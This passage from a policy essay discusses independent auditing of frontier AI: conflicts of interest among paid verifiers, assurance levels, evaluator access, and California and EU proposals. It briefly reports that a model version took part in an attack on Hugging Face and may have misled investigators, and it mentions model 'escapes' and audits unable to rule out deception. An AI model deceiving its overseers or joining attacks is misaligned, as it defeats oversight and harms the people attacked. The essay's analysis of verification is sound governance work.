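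He also gives the example of accounting firms. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000. Suppose an AI verifier earns $3 million a year from one developer and would lose the contract by being strict. If there were a 5% chance of anyone discovering its leniency, the fine would have to exceed $60 million, about 80 times what FTX's accountants paid, to outweigh a single year's fee.

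Scholl argues that some AI customers might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The buyer of a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because the buyer would suffer from a fire.

SB 813 partly answers this objection by barring any payment that depends on the result of an assessment. This removes the most direct incentive for favorable assessments, but a developer can still choose a different verifier the next year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will be invited back, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

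Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool resources in an assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. Pooling would weaken the financial tie between any one developer and its assessor. But the Forum represents the developers, so the fund would need managers who could pay for assessments that no developer wanted.

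A more direct remedy is for the state to assign verifiers. An expert group that included Hadfield advised California in November 2026 to consider this. Scholl had already objected that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing. But a state could assign more work to the verifiers that are best at finding faults planted in test models, so that they would compete for the state's approval instead of the developer's.

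Scholl's objection is strong against a scheme in which developers choose and pay their own verifiers, and much weaker against one in which the state assigns them. It also doesn't justify relying on developers' own tests, because a developer has at least as much reason to be lenient with itself. But a lenient verifier is worse than none if people trust its approval more than they would have trusted the developer's word.

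### Grading the assurance instead of the model

A regulator can also ask how much an audit could rule out, whichever test the auditor used. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The last column of the table illustrates the levels with a hypothetical audit of xAI's former limit on restricted questions.

| Level | What the level involves | How an auditor might check a limit of 1 answer per 20 restricted questions |
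|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on the company's information about a particular system | Tests the model the company supplies and trusts that it is the released one |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a wider view of the company | Also reads the original test records and interviews the staff who ran the tests |
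| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, but not yet feasible | Independently confirms which model the public service runs |
| AAL-4 | Able to rule out deception that matters to the conclusion, but not yet feasible | Also rules out a second, hidden set of results |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of advanced models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A law could require AAL-2 without naming a benchmark. Customers could also use the levels to distinguish a good result with little assurance from a worse result that an auditor had checked thoroughly.

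The assurance levels don't settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Two AAL-2 auditors with the same records could choose different proxies for autonomy, and more access doesn't fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria and protect the validity of their tests, but an assurance level can't guarantee that they succeed.

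An audit result can also go out of date within days. Under the proposal, each report would list the conditions its findings depend on, such as a particular model version and safety filter. If the developer changed the filter, the findings would lapse until somebody checked the system again.

The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. Some of its authors work at organisations that would benefit from its recommendations, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. The proposal therefore deserves a close look, though these authors also know best how difficult it is to get access.

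Evaluators have also begun to set rules for themselves. AEF-1, a standard from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, but doesn't prescribe a test. If an evaluator didn't meet these conditions, a reader would have reason to give its findings less weight, even if the test was excellent.

AVERI and Google have tried part of what the higher levels would need. According to MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Gemini on questions that Google never saw, while Google kept the model's weights from AVERI. Hardware checks helped keep each side's material hidden, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score. The pilot shows that an assessor can test a model without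 revealing its questions or receiving the weights, but it does not rule out deception, because Google still controlled part of the process that AVERI had to trust.

### Outside assessment in late 2026

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to NPR, they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose an undemanding auditor would face no penalty under it.

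Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. At the time, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors.

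Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public record doesn't settle the matter. If other employees believe Balesni and Korbak, they may tell evaluators less, even if the contracts allow them to say more.

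The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows how far an assessor can depend on the company it assesses. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied for free. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them or otherwise misled them. Using a second model from another company, or having people read a random sample of the messages, could have reduced this doubt.

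Europe has given part of this work to a public body. The AI Act's scientific panel, which began in June 2026 with 60 independent experts, can alert the European Commission to a concrete risk from a general-purpose model, and the Commission can then use its investigative powers. The developer doesn't choose the experts, which answers one of Scholl's worries, but the panel is an advisory body and not a testing laboratory.

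Political support for outside assessment is growing faster than the means to carry it out. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a statement in favour of independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum more cautiously recommends outside assessment "where appropriate".

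#### California's next step and Carnegie's advice

The Carnegie report, published on 10 November, treats SB 53 as a first step. It advises California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also names early choices that will matter for years, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The level of detail will partly determine how useful later audits can be, because a vague framework would give auditors little to check.

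Eight days later, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency, reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order an immediate shutdown if a model posed an imminent threat of catastrophe.

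These recommendations would restore two things that SB 813 lost: state standards and a reason for developers to submit to verification. They aren't binding, so the legislature would have to pass new laws to adopt them. Verifiers would also have to design tests for properties that researchers still can't measure well. If two licensed verifiers designed different tests, a developer could again be legal under one and illegal under the other, so the state would need a way to compare the tests.

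### Evidence that could settle the dispute

People disagree partly about whether it is worse to punish an honest company or to let a dangerous model through, and no experiment can decide that. Their positions also depend on several facts that nobody has yet established.

Penalties are arbitrary only if testers still disagree widely after agreeing on a procedure. Having ten or more laboratories test the same model would show how much they disagree. A regulator could then penalise only results that exceed the limit by a margin large enough to allow for that disagreement. If results from different laboratories had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and the limit was 50%, penalising only results of 55% or more would wrongly penalise a model exactly at the limit about 5% of the time. For a property such as autonomy, laboratories might disagree too much for any limit to be useful yet.

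The case for enforcing honesty would be weaker if disclosure laws made declarations vaguer. Researchers could count the numerical limits and named tests in developers' frameworks before and after SB 53 took effect, and compare them with the frameworks of companies the law does not cover. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after the law took effect, but that is only one company, and it may have had other reasons.

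Researchers could test Scholl's prediction by planting known faults in models and giving the models to verifiers, some chosen by developers and others assigned at random. If assigned verifiers found 80% of the faults and chosen ones found 60%, researchers would need about 80 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are too few leading developers for 160 separate audits, so each audit would have to include several faults. The annual reports that SB 813 requires from verifiers won't provide this evidence, because they cover methods, funding and governance but not how many faults a verifier finds or misses.

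Outcome standards need evidence that common incidents predict rare disasters. Newsom's expert group recommends that developers report more kinds of incidents, and critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Several years of such reports could show whether developers with many small escapes also have more serious ones. The reports probably couldn't show whether small escapes predict catastrophes, because catastrophes will hopefully remain too rare to compare across developers.

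The EU's postponement of Article 15 will provide evidence on whether waiting produces better tests. If the standards bodies finish usable methods for measuring accuracy before December 2027, the postponement will have achieved its purpose. If they don't, EU lawmakers will have to choose between enforcing Article 15 without an agreed method and postponing it again.
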